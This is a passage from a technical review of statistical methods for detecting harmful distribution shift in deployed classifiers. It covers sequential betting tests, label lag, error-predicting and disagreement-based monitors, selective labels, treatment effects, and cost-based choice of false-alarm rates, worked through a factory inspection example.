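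The margin shrinks only as the expert finds outliers. In simulations, the system had to send the expert all of the first 1,770 inputs when 20% were outliers, and all of the first 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 outliers. If the same number applied to the inspection line, with 1 outlier in 1,000, the expert would have to examine about 354,000 photographs before the system could send fewer. The researchers chose a smaller margin by simulation because the one in their proof was too cautious, so a system with the full guarantee would take longer.

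A new lamp on the line could make normal parts look strange and greatly increase the expert's workload, but it would not affect this cap, because the share of missed outliers depends only on what outliers look like. If the outliers themselves change, old labels become misleading. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore tried using only the most recent confirmed outliers. A small window detected the change sooner, but the system then flagged more normal inputs than necessary, because it never collected enough labels to shrink the margin further. In their simulations, a window of 10,000 was a better compromise than one of 5,000.

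### House numbers among animals and vehicles

All these methods set a cut-off for single inputs. The operator also needs to know whether a given cut-off still works as the stream changes. Timans and colleagues tested this with a network trained on the animal and vehicle photographs of CIFAR-10. They mixed in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection as outliers. The share of outliers started at zero and rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The outlier score was the entropy of the network's predicted class probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure.

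The risk was the share of wrong flagging decisions, counting both false alarms and misses. The tolerated risk ε and the permitted chance δ of a false alarm about that risk were both 10%. The researchers monitored a range of cut-offs in parallel because each exceeds the tolerated risk at a different time. A very low cut-off flags too many normal photographs from the start. A cut-off so high that the detector never flags anything is acceptable until outliers make up more than 10% of the stream.

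The experiments compared the wealth process, which bets that the risk is above ε, with a running average that raises an alarm as soon as it exceeds ε. Each setting had 50 trials. The table gives the mean delay over all trials and cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs for which the running average raised false alarms in more than 10% of trials. The wealth process raised no false alarms in any setting.

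| Window | Labels per step | Running average: mean delay | Running average: cut-offs over the 10% limit | Wealth process: mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps |
| 200 steps | 1 | 180 steps | 4% | 355 steps |
| 50 steps | 1 | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps |
| 10 steps | 1 | 37 steps | 73% | 394 steps |
| 50 steps | 10 | 68 steps | 4% | 176 steps |
| 50 steps | 50 | 74 steps | 0% | 131 steps |

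With a window of 50 and one label per step, the running average looks more than four times as fast, but 71% of its cut-offs broke the limit on false alarms. If the true risk is 8%, a window of 50 labels has a 21% chance of containing six or more errors, which takes the average above 10%, so a false alarm is almost inevitable over hundreds of steps.

The delay of 77 steps is also misleading, because Timans and colleagues count an alarm before the violation as a negative delay. If a third of alarms came 200 steps early and the rest 200 steps late, the mean delay would be only 67 steps. In their trials without any shift, early alarms gave the running average with this window a mean delay of −102 steps.

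The fairest comparison is in the last row of the table, where the running average raised almost no false alarms. The wealth process took 131 steps in that row and the running average took 74, so the guarantee added 57 steps of delay.

Those steps used 50 labels each, so the wealth process needed about 6,550 labels after the violation, compared with 349 when it received one label per step. If an inspector can re-check only a fixed number of parts per hour, batches of 50 make the wait much longer. This is partly because the researchers averaged each batch into a single bet. If the labels within a batch are independent, an operator could bet on them one after another and get more evidence from the same labels.

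The absence of false alarms suggests that the wealth process was more conservative than necessary. For a single cut-off, no false alarms in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, but there were none at any cut-off or setting. The cap covers an endless stream, while these streams lasted 1,500 steps, and the false-alarm rate comes close to the cap only if the risk stays near ε for a long time. An operator who can accept a false alarm in 10% of such streams could set the alarm threshold below 1/δ = 10 and detect violations sooner. The operator would have to choose the new threshold by simulation, and the guarantee would no longer apply at the 10% level.

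A guarantee can also delay detection far more than it did here. Two other betting procedures in the experiment had the same limit on false alarms and also raised none, but with a window of 50 and single labels, their average detection delays were 444 and 833 steps.

The guarantee did not slow detection of a large and sudden shift. When all inputs became outliers early in the stream, the wealth process with single labels took 91 steps to detect the change, and the running average took 104. Most of that delay came from a rule that prevented both methods from raising an alarm in the first 100 steps of the stream.

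### The same comparison on other data

Timans and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets that change naturally over time. In both, the model returned a set or range of possible answers, and the loss was 1 if the true answer was missing. The limits were again 10%.

The first dataset consists of satellite images of buildings and land use. The researchers trained a classifier on images from 2002 to 2012 and tested it on those from the next five years. With one label per simulated day and a window of a year, the mean delay was 137 days for the running average and 239 for the wealth process. About 3% of the running average's cut-offs broke the limit. With 50 labels per day, both methods took 52 days and neither raised a false alarm.

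The second dataset records the gradual wear of a ship's gas turbine. The running average, with a window of 200 recordings, took 293 recordings to detect the wear. The wealth process took 419, and again neither raised a false alarm. The running average was the better monitor here, but an operator could hardly have known that in advance. With a window of 50, 9% of the running average's cut-offs broke the limit, and on the photographs of animals and vehicles even a window of 200 was too short for some cut-offs.

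Leong found a smaller increase in detection delay when testing for any change in a safety classifier's scores. On 120 streams, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a simulated threshold took 27.5 messages on average to detect a change, and a betting test with a nominal 5% cap on false alarms took 35.7. Both used the same 500 reference scores. In a separate test, unusual messages gradually rose to 30% of the stream. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught 13 of 30 such shifts with 100 reference scores and all 30 with 500. An operator may therefore gain more from collecting reference data than from switching tests.

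### Recalibrating the threshold or raising an alarm

How well a simulated threshold limits false alarms depends on the data used to set it. Leong ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on streams without a shift, recorded the highest value in each, and set the threshold so that about 3% of these values exceeded it. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 4.3% on messages like those used for calibration. On a broader mix of harmless messages, which included computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the rate rose to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on that mix, the rate fell to 2.6%.

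Recalibration therefore removed most of the false alarms without changing the classifier. The figures come from one classifier, and the mix was easier than real traffic because Leong had removed every message that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. The figures also don't measure how much longer the recalibrated monitor takes to detect a harmful shift.

Leong separately tested what a system could do after a correct alarm. Each classifier returned a set of possible labels, designed to contain the true one 90% of the time. When Leong reworded harmful messages, this rate fell to between 17% and 40%, depending on the classifier. Giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new messages raised the rate from 40% to 79% for one classifier, but by at most 1.5 percentage points for the other three. For those three, the method found no old examples that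 resembled the new messages, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. Compressing the data first largely solved this problem for two classifiers on one other type of shift.

Leong did not test recalibration as a substitute for an alarm. Using it that way would be risky because recalibration makes the monitor treat recent data as normal, even if the classifier is failing on those data. An operator should raise the alarm first, have people label a sample of the new inputs, and recalibrate only if the error rate is still acceptable.

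## Monitoring with late or missing labels

The detection delays so far are measured in labelled parts. An operator who labels only a few predictions, or learns the labels months later, waits much longer for an alarm.

### How label lag adds to delay

*Label lag* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true label. Suppose a monitor needs n labelled cases from after a shift, and the operator makes r predictions a day and labels a share s of them. Then

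total delay ≈ label lag + n / (s × r)

The first-order formula gives a detection delay of about 446 labelled parts for a CUSUM when the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. If an inspector re-checks a random 1% of parts, the line makes about 44,600 parts before the alarm, and the classifier makes about 2,230 extra wrong decisions, compared with 22 if every part were re-checked. At one part every ten seconds, this takes just over five days, so a label lag of an hour adds little to the delay.

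False alarms also become rarer when only 1% of parts are re-checked, since one per 10,000 labelled parts is one per million parts made. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 100,000 parts made can lower the threshold, but the detection delay only falls to 33,400 parts. Re-checking 5% of parts instead of 1% cuts the delay to about 8,900 parts.

In lending, most of the detection delay is label lag. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a lag of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A lender that grants 1,000 loans a month grants 446 in about two weeks, but with a 12-month lag it grants 12,000 loans after a shift before it learns the outcome of the first one. Labelling a larger share of the loans does not shorten that wait.

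*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that a long delay in receiving labels can make a good monitor useless. In a simulation with mental-health data, it tested a monitor designed to detect a 5% drop in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right). When labels arrived immediately, the monitor raised an alarm soon after the classifier began to fail. With a realistic delay of months or years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. Monitoring the inputs instead did not solve the problem, because tests on the three most important features found no shift, and a test on all 22 features raised occasional alarms unrelated to how far the data had drifted.

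A sequential test can keep its cap on false alarms even when labels arrive late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a wealth process that takes independent losses in the order their labels arrive and fixes each bet before the next labels come in. The proof requires the lag to be unrelated to the outcome. Loans break this condition, because a borrower can default after three months but can finish repaying only at the end of the loan. A lender that counts outcomes as they arrive therefore sees mostly defaults at first, which can cause a false alarm. The lender can avoid this by counting every loan at the same age, but must then wait as long for every label as for the latest one.

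### Predicting the errors

The simplest way to estimate the error rate without labels is to use the classifier's confidence. If its confidence is 95% on each decision, the estimated error rate is 5%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the main open-source tool of this kind and warns that the tool's estimates become biased when the relation between inputs and labels changes, usually making the model look better than it is. For example, the estimate can stay at 5% when the actual error rate is 10%.

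In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors.

1. Train the error predictor on labelled data that the classifier did not learn from.
2. On further labelled data, choose a cut-off above which the predictor flags an input as a likely error. The cut-off should catch as many errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
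3. After deployment, track the share of inputs flagged and subtract the share of false flags measured in step 2. Raise an alarm when a lower bound on the result, valid at all times, exceeds the limit.

Suppose the predictor flags 4.5% of parts under the old lamp, 4% correctly and 0.5% wrongly. Under the new lamp it flags 8.5%. If false flags still make up at most 0.5% of parts, the error rate must be at least 8%, above the tolerated 7%. The true error rate is higher, at 10%, because the predictor misses a fifth of the errors.

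The method extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and has the same kind of lifetime cap on false alarms. The cap depends on the extra assumption that the share of false flags among all inputs since deployment never exceeds their share in the calibration data.

In their main experiments, Amoukou and colleagues use a more sensitive version, which compares correctly flagged errors before and after deployment (4% and 8% in the example). Its cap covers only this comparison, so it may raise an alarm when errors become easier to predict but no more common, even though the total risk has not changed.

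The experiments covered 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

This comparison favours the first monitor. Each monitor was judged against a version of itself that had the true labels. The first monitor's labelled version counted 2,971 shifts as harmful, and the second's counted only 1,218. When more shifts count as harmful, an alarm is more likely to be right by chance.

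The monitor performed worse on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census records from single US states and applied them to other states and years. Only 2% of the alarms were false, and detection took an average of 427 records after the shift, but the monitor missed 52% of the harmful shifts.

### Watching for disagreement

Many classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs. When they disagree about a new input, some must be wrong, possibly including the deployed classifier.

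D3M, Nguyen and colleagues' monitor for deployments without labels, uses this idea. It trains a network whose last layer describes a range of plausible classifiers instead of just one. For each of 1,000 batches of familiar inputs, it draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed classifier. After deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest disagreement rate is in the top 10% of the recorded rates.

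This limits the false-positive rate per check to about 10% when nothing has changed. A factory that checks one batch a day should expect about three false alarms a month.

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected, by the number of unlabelled inputs in the batch.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
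| A new collection of animal and vehicle photographs | 40% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

An operator should expect worse results than Nguyen and colleagues reported. They chose the monitor's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in the test, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also kept training new versions until ten had a false-positive rate below 10% on fresh familiar data, and reported only those ten. An operator can at least copy this second step by testing the monitor on old data before using it. Results for small batches also varied widely between versions, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients in batches of 50 inputs.

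D3M raised few alarms during a benign shift, in which a hospital model that predicted deaths within 14 days stayed about as accurate for several years after its training data ended.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Zhang and colleagues keep a small supply of true labels and use a second model to guess the rest. Their *prediction-powered risk monitoring* estimates the risk at each step as

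η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled inputs) + (average true loss on labelled inputs) − η × (average predicted loss on labelled inputs)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose η is 1 and the second model puts the error rate at 6% for both groups of parts, but the true labels show 10%. The estimate is 6 + 10 − 6 = 10%. The second model's bias cancels out however bad the model is, as long as the labelled parts are a random sample of the stream.

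The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to these estimates. Its lifetime cap on false alarms therefore holds however accurate the guesses are, as long as some true labels are available at every step.

The guesses reduce the estimate's variance. With plenty of unlabelled data and the best η, Zhang and colleagues' variance formula implies that the variance falls by the share of the variation in true losses that the second model explains. If that share is 25%, near the top of the range for Amoukou and colleagues' error predictors, the monitor needs roughly 25% fewer labels. That would shorten the inspection line's wait from 44,600 parts to about 33,500.

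Part of this gain is lost because the bound has to allow for a wider range of values. The estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, while an ordinary average loss stays between 0 and 1. If the second model is poor, the monitor can be slower than one that uses only the true labels.

The measured gains of prediction-powered monitoring over monitoring with labels alone are modest. In one test, an image classifier received gradually noisier photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled photographs per step. The risk passed its limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760 and monitoring with labels alone at about step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the risk passed its limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500 and monitoring with labels alone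 at about step 530.

Alarms came earlier with a better second model. Across five models that guessed the answers, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest when η was adjusted during monitoring. With η fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, almost no earlier than with labels alone. The default cap in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter cap would lengthen the delays.

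### When the error predictor fails too

A shift that harms the classifier may also harm the model meant to detect the problem. For example, a new lamp might make cracks undetectable both to the classifier and to every other model trained on photographs taken under the old lamp.

Amoukou and colleagues' error predictor would flag no more parts than before, so their monitor would raise no alarm while the error rate doubled. This would not violate the monitor's guarantee, which covers false alarms but not missed shifts. If the lamp instead made good parts look difficult, false flags might rise from 0.5% of parts to 4.5%. The monitor would count the extra 4 percentage points as errors, and the cap on false alarms would no longer hold.

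They found that their assumption about false flags held about half the time in their own experiments. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. This excess should be compared with the permitted increase in risk, but they call it small by comparing it with a 20% limit on false alarms, which is a different quantity. On the inspection line, an excess of one point would be half of the two-point allowance. With an allowance of zero, as in their experiments, even a small lasting excess can eventually cause a false alarm, because the bound tightens as data accumulate.

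D3M's theory assumes that the correct label for a given input never changes. If it does change, the alternative classifiers may all agree and be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can fail even when labels are stable, if the alternatives can disagree with the deployed classifier as much on old inputs as on new ones. The detection rate then falls to around the false-positive rate, and larger batches don't help. A more accurate classifier makes this failure less likely.

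A D3M alarm also doesn't prove harm. The proof that more disagreement means more errors requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the *total variation distance* between old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. But another step of the same proof implies that disagreement can't rise by more than that distance, so the condition is never met. The limit on false positives covers only shifts that leave disagreement unchanged or lower, so it doesn't apply to a benign shift that makes the alternatives disagree while the deployed classifier remains right.

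Prediction-powered monitoring keeps its cap on false alarms in all these cases, because the random sample of true labels reveals the hidden cracks. However, the useless guesses delay detection. On the inspection line, the wait would return to about 44,600 parts, or somewhat more because of the wider range.

### Selective labels

Random sampling is essential here, but many operators don't have it. Labels are *selective* when a decision determines which cases are labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the test that would settle their diagnosis.

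If the factory re-checks only rejected parts, the inspector never sees a defective part that the classifier passed. A lamp that hides cracks could then double the classifier's error rate without increasing the number of errors the inspector finds. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Similarly, a lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

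The bias from checking only some items depends on how those items are selected. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes random audits from audits that depend on the model's prediction. Random audits give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If the inspector re-checks 10% of rejected parts and 0.5% of passed ones, the raw error rate among re-checked parts is misleading, but the factory can correct it by counting each re-checked reject 10 times and each re-checked pass 200 times. No weight can correct for parts that have no chance of a re-check. The correction also fails if selection depends on the label itself, as when a factory learns about passed parts only from customers who complain.

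*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a case where ordering more audits is not an option, because treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest determine for which patients doctors can observe recovery. As an alternative to audits, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences between human decision-makers, since a lenient one produces labels for cases that a strict one would have left unlabeled.

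### When treatment changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose an algorithm warns that a patient is likely to develop septic shock, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The warning may have been wrong, or the antibiotics may have prevented the shock. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies how to monitor such an algorithm.

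A simple approach is to monitor only untreated patients, because treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. But the algorithm predicted a low risk for most of them, and the mix of untreated patients changes as doctors come to trust the algorithm more or less.

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have a low predicted risk and 200 have a high one. The error rate is 5% in the low-risk group and 30% in the high-risk group. Without treatment, the overall error rate would be 10%. Within each group, treatment is unrelated to the errors.

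| What happens | High-risk patients treated | True error rate | Error rate among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 of 200 | 10% | 6.5% |
| Doctors trust the algorithm less | 50 of 200 | 10% | 8.9% |
| Doctors trust it more, and its high-risk error rate rises to 50% | 190 of 200 | 14% | 5.6% |

In the second row, a monitor could raise a false alarm even though the algorithm hasn't changed. In the third, the algorithm has become worse but looks better, so the monitor may raise an alarm late or not at all.

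Feng and colleagues say that ignoring treatment in this way can significantly delay detection. In the appendix simulation they refer to, however, a CUSUM on the raw error rate instead raised far too many false alarms when treatment suddenly began to follow the predictions more closely.

Their remedy is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, the error rate among untreated high-risk patients stays at 30% until the algorithm changes, however many of them doctors treat. This works under either of two conditions:

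- Among patients with the same predicted risk, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. This holds if doctors rely only on the prediction. If they also use other recorded facts, the monitor can take those into account too.
- Doctors use information that nobody recorded, but the resulting bias stays constant over time. The measured rates are then wrong, but changes in them are real.

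They monitor these rates with a version of CUSUM, setting its threshold by simulation to cap the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. In their tests, the cap held only when the monitor started with enough data from before any shift.

When the algorithm got worse mainly for high-risk patients, greater trust in it still lengthened the detection delay, because few of those patients remained untreated. A rival method weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated. It detected nothing at the highest level of trust, even when given the true probabilities. Trust made little difference when the algorithm also got worse for low-risk patients.

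The second condition can also fail. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the algorithm got worse, and the chance of detection dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely.

They also applied the monitor to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using hospital records from San Francisco and a 20% cap on false alarms. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. They suggest three possible causes: the pandemic changed which patients had surgery, the virus affected patients' health, or the anaesthesia department changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. Nobody knows when the model began to fail, so the detection delay is unknown.

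## From costs to a tolerable false-alarm rate

If false alarms and detection delay both have a price, there is an average run length γ at which their combined cost is lowest.

### The cheapest average run length

Let a false alarm cost C_F. Let each decision after an undetected shift cost C_D more than it would have cost before, and let shifts begin at a rate of ρ per decision. False alarms then cost C_F/γ per decision. By Lorden's first-order limit, each shift goes unnoticed for about ln γ/D decisions. Together,

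cost per decision = C_F/γ + ρ · C_D · ln γ / D

A higher γ lowers the cost of false alarms and raises the cost of delay. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C_F/γ² + ρ·C_D/(D·γ), equals zero, which gives

γ* = C_F · D / (ρ · C_D)

On the inspection line, D is 0.0207 for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Suppose a lamp fails once per 100,000 parts on average and C_D is 2. The failed lamp causes one extra wrong decision per 20 parts, so each extra one costs 40.

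| Cost of a false alarm | γ* | Predicted delay | False alarms per lamp failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103,000 parts | 559 parts | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 10.3 million parts | 782 parts | about 0.01 |

When false alarms cost 100 times as much, the operator should make them 100 times rarer. This adds only 223 parts to the detection delay, which means about 11 extra wrong decisions per lamp failure.

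The number of false alarms per real shift at γ* is C_D/(C_F·D), which doesn't depend on how often shifts happen. If a false alarm costs 100, about half of the lowest-cost monitor's alarms are false.

### What the rule assumes

The first-order formula overstates the delay. The closer approximation for CUSUM gives 313 parts instead of 559, and 535 instead of 782. The error is about 246 parts in both cases, so it hardly changes γ*.

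The rule also assumes that the monitor restarts after every false alarm and that someone repairs the fault as soon as a correct alarm sounds. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification* (Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2015) describes this setting, in which a monitor may go through many false alarms before a distant shift, and links it to cost models for factory control charts. If the shift comes late enough, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure exactly minimizes the average delay for a given γ. *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013) adds that a false alarm in this setting should cost much less than detecting the shift one observation late. On the inspection line, a false alarm costs at least 50 times as much as one observation of delay. The rule for γ* can still be used there because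 it includes the cost of every false alarm.

The formula also assumes that every decision provides an observation. If an inspector re-checks only a share s of the parts, false alarms come once every γ/s parts and the delay grows to ln γ/(s·D) parts. The best run length is then s²γ* re-checked parts. With 1% of parts re-checked and a false alarm cost of 10,000, that is about 1,030 re-checked parts, or 103,000 parts made. With a false alarm cost of 100, the formula gives 10 re-checked parts, which is far too few for a first-order formula to be reliable. A fixed label lag raises the cost of each shift by the same amount at every γ, so it doesn't change γ*.

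Finally, C_D must stay constant during the delay. Halme and Koivunen give financial losses and power grid failures as cases where the harm may compound. They describe Poor's result that if the cost grows by a factor β with each further observation, the best procedure is a CUSUM that adds ln β to every score. If each further part costs 1% more than the one before, the monitor adds about 0.01 to every score, so its sum rises faster after a shift.

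### A smaller shift than planned

A CUSUM designed for a rise to 10% may meet a smaller one. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, prove that a wrong guess about the shift leaves the guaranteed minimum run length intact. But the delay is then at most about

ln γ / (D − D′)

where D is the divergence between the real shifted data and the old data, and D′ is the divergence between the real shifted data and the data the operator planned for. If the error rate rises to 8%, D − D′ is 0.0057, so evidence builds up at about a quarter of the planned speed. At 7.2%, where this CUSUM stops drifting upwards, the difference is slightly negative. Wu and Yang report that the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure grows without limit in this case.

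The closer approximation gives these delays for a CUSUM designed for 10%:

| Actual error rate after the shift | Delay at γ = 103,000 | Delay at γ = 10.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 313 parts | 535 parts |
| 8% | 780 parts | 1,540 parts |
| 7.2% | 1,550 parts | 4,130 parts |

Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay only if the shift is as large as planned. The longer run length increases the delay by 71% at 10% but by 166% at 7.2%. An operator who worries about small shifts should design the monitor for one. Designing for a smaller shift also lowers γ*, roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, because D shrinks with the square of the size while C_D shrinks only in proportion to it.

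Planning for too small a shift also delays detection. Du and colleagues calculated delays for normally distributed data with a run length of 100. When the mean moved by one standard deviation, a procedure designed for a tenth of that shift took 9.9 observations to detect it, compared with 5.5 for one designed for the right size. A *change-point model*, which compares the data before and after every possible starting point, can be used instead and needs no guess at either error rate. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, such a model did substantially better than a CUSUM whose assumed rates before and after the change were both 10 percentage points too high.

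### Shiryaev's formulation

Albert Shiryaev had put a price on both errors in the 1960s. He treated the start of the shift as random, with the same chance ρ of beginning at each observation, and looked for the alarm time that minimises

P(alarm before the shift) + λ · E[delay]

Here λ is C_D/C_F, the cost of one observation's delay divided by the cost of a false alarm. Shiryaev proved that the best monitor tracks the probability p that the shift has begun and raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold. Before each observation, p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the shift may have just started. After the observation, the monitor multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀. On the inspection line, an error doubles the odds that the lamp has failed, and a correct decision lowers them by about 5%. With a threshold of 1 − α, the chance that the alarm is false is at most α.

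If a false alarm costs 10,000, the best α is about C_D/(C_F·D), or 1%, so the monitor should wait until it is 99% sure. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the first-order delay as

|ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|)

This comes to only 224 parts, compared with 782 from the rule for γ*. The formula describes the delay as α shrinks towards zero with ρ fixed, and it leaves out the evidence needed to overcome the low initial probability of a lamp failure. Including that evidence, another ln(1/ρ) or 11.5 nats, brings the delay back to 782 parts. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that the first-order formula can be inaccurate unless α is very small.

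The two approaches give different results when false alarms have a low cost. Shiryaev's problem ends at the first alarm, so if a false alarm costs 100, the plan with the lowest cost is to raise one almost immediately and avoid any later delay. A factory can't avoid later delay this way, because its lamp can still fail after the false alarm, so the version with repeated alarms suits it better. The procedures are closely related, since Shiryaev's statistic turns into the Shiryaev–Roberts one as ρ approaches zero (*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, 2011).

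### A loss function for comparing monitors

Researchers face the same problem when one monitor is faster and another raises fewer false alarms. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, give each monitor a penalty of C₁ for every false alarm and C₂ for a missed shift. A correct alarm gets a penalty between 0 and C₂, which grows with the delay, and grows faster if more of the inputs have changed.

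One experiment compared two monitors on 15 streams of images in which the subject gradually changed, for example from animals to plants. The first monitor repeated an ordinary two-sample test without correcting for the repetition. It took 14.3 batches on average to detect the change and raised six false alarms, all in two of the streams. The second, a change-point model with a threshold that rises over time, took 19.6 batches on average and raised no false alarms. With equal penalties of 0.5, the change-point model had the lower average loss, 0.45 against 0.53.

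That result depends on how heavily a false alarm is weighted relative to a missed shift. The repeated test had the lower loss in nine of the 15 streams, and the published scores imply that it would have had the lower loss overall if a false alarm had counted less than about 62% as much as a missed shift. With a different measure of the change in the images, the repeated test raised 32 false alarms, and the break-even weight fell to 12%.

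The loss function also penalizes long delays too little for a setting like the inspection line, where each additional defective part costs as much as the first. In the gradual changes, a delay of 20 batches already incurred about 93% of the penalty for missing the shift, so waiting longer added almost nothing.

### Robots that stop and start again

A monitor can predict failures well and still cost more than it saves. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms that handle objects. An alarm made the robot abandon its attempt, reset and start again. The paper measured costs in resets and set the cost of time so that a typical successful attempt cost 0.1 resets.

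They derive the share of successful attempts that a monitor can interrupt before it becomes more expensive than never intervening:

f* = [p/(1 − p)] · d · c · (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and c is the cost of one time step. A failed attempt lasts T_f steps, so an alarm at step t_d saves T_f − t_d steps. C_never is the expected cost of completing a task with no monitor. Δ is the cost of a reset minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have needed.

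For one robot, 13.7% of attempts failed, each after 220 steps. The monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. It caught 88% of the failures, at step 133 on average. Each correct alarm saved about 0.09 resets, and each false alarm wasted about 1.24. Because there were six successful attempts for every failure, false alarms on 1.0% of successful attempts were enough to cancel the savings.

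Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step could interrupt only 2.8% to 3.3% of successful attempts before doing more harm than good. For a second robot, the range was 2.0% to 2.4%. The real monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, which was already too high, and the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Using the monitor led to 0.0835 more resets per completed task than never intervening (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139).

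Across several monitors and test sets, the monitors passed on standard measures of detection accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed a saving over never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data. Monitoring did reduce costs in some tests with weakened robots. Where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor saved 0.043 resets per task.

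The 2.0–3.3% ceiling depends on the kind of failure in the study. All 262 failures were timeouts, so an undetected failure wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and an alarm prevented that damage, the first robot's break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 35% under the same formula.

### How much an alarm can save

An alarm is worth acting on only if the response helps. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) includes this in a cost model for business processes. An intervention costs c_in and a bad outcome costs c_out. The effectiveness, eff, is the share of c_out that the intervention avoids. An unnecessary intervention also costs c_com, for example when a customer leaves after the bank blocks a valid card.

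| | A bad outcome was coming | No bad outcome was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | c_in + (1 − eff) · c_out | c_in + c_com |
| No alarm | c_out | 0 |

Alarms pay for themselves if

(number of correct alarms) × (eff · c_out − c_in) > (number of false alarms) × (c_in + c_com)

If eff · c_out is less than c_in, no detector can make the alarms worthwhile, however accurate it is. Otherwise, the share of alarms that are correct has to exceed

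(c_in + c_com) / (eff · c_out + c_com)

For example, suppose a replacement card costs 5, a fraud costs 500, and blocking a valid card loses the bank 45 on average. If blocking prevents 60% of the fraud, at least 14% of alarms must be correct for the bank to break even. If the alarm comes so late that blocking prevents only 10%, the minimum rises to 53%, so the bank can tolerate fewer false alarms.

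Teinemaa and colleagues tested the model on records of loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits. The best policy was never to raise an alarm when an intervention cost as much as the bad outcome, and always to raise one when the bad outcome cost far more than the intervention. Between these extremes, a threshold tuned to the costs on past cases almost always did better than a fixed one.

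### Choosing the response

The response to an alarm determines C_F, and so it also determines γ*. Suppose an engineer on the inspection line charges 100 to investigate an alarm and takes as long as the line needs to make 1,000 parts. In the meantime, the factory has four options:

- keep using the classifier
- switch to an older classifier that gets 7% of parts wrong under either lamp
- pay people 3 per part to check the decisions, which removes the extra errors
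- stop the line and lose 10 per part

The table gives the best run length for each option. The last column adds up the false alarms, the first-order detection delay and the response to the real alarm.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | γ* | Total cost per lamp failure |
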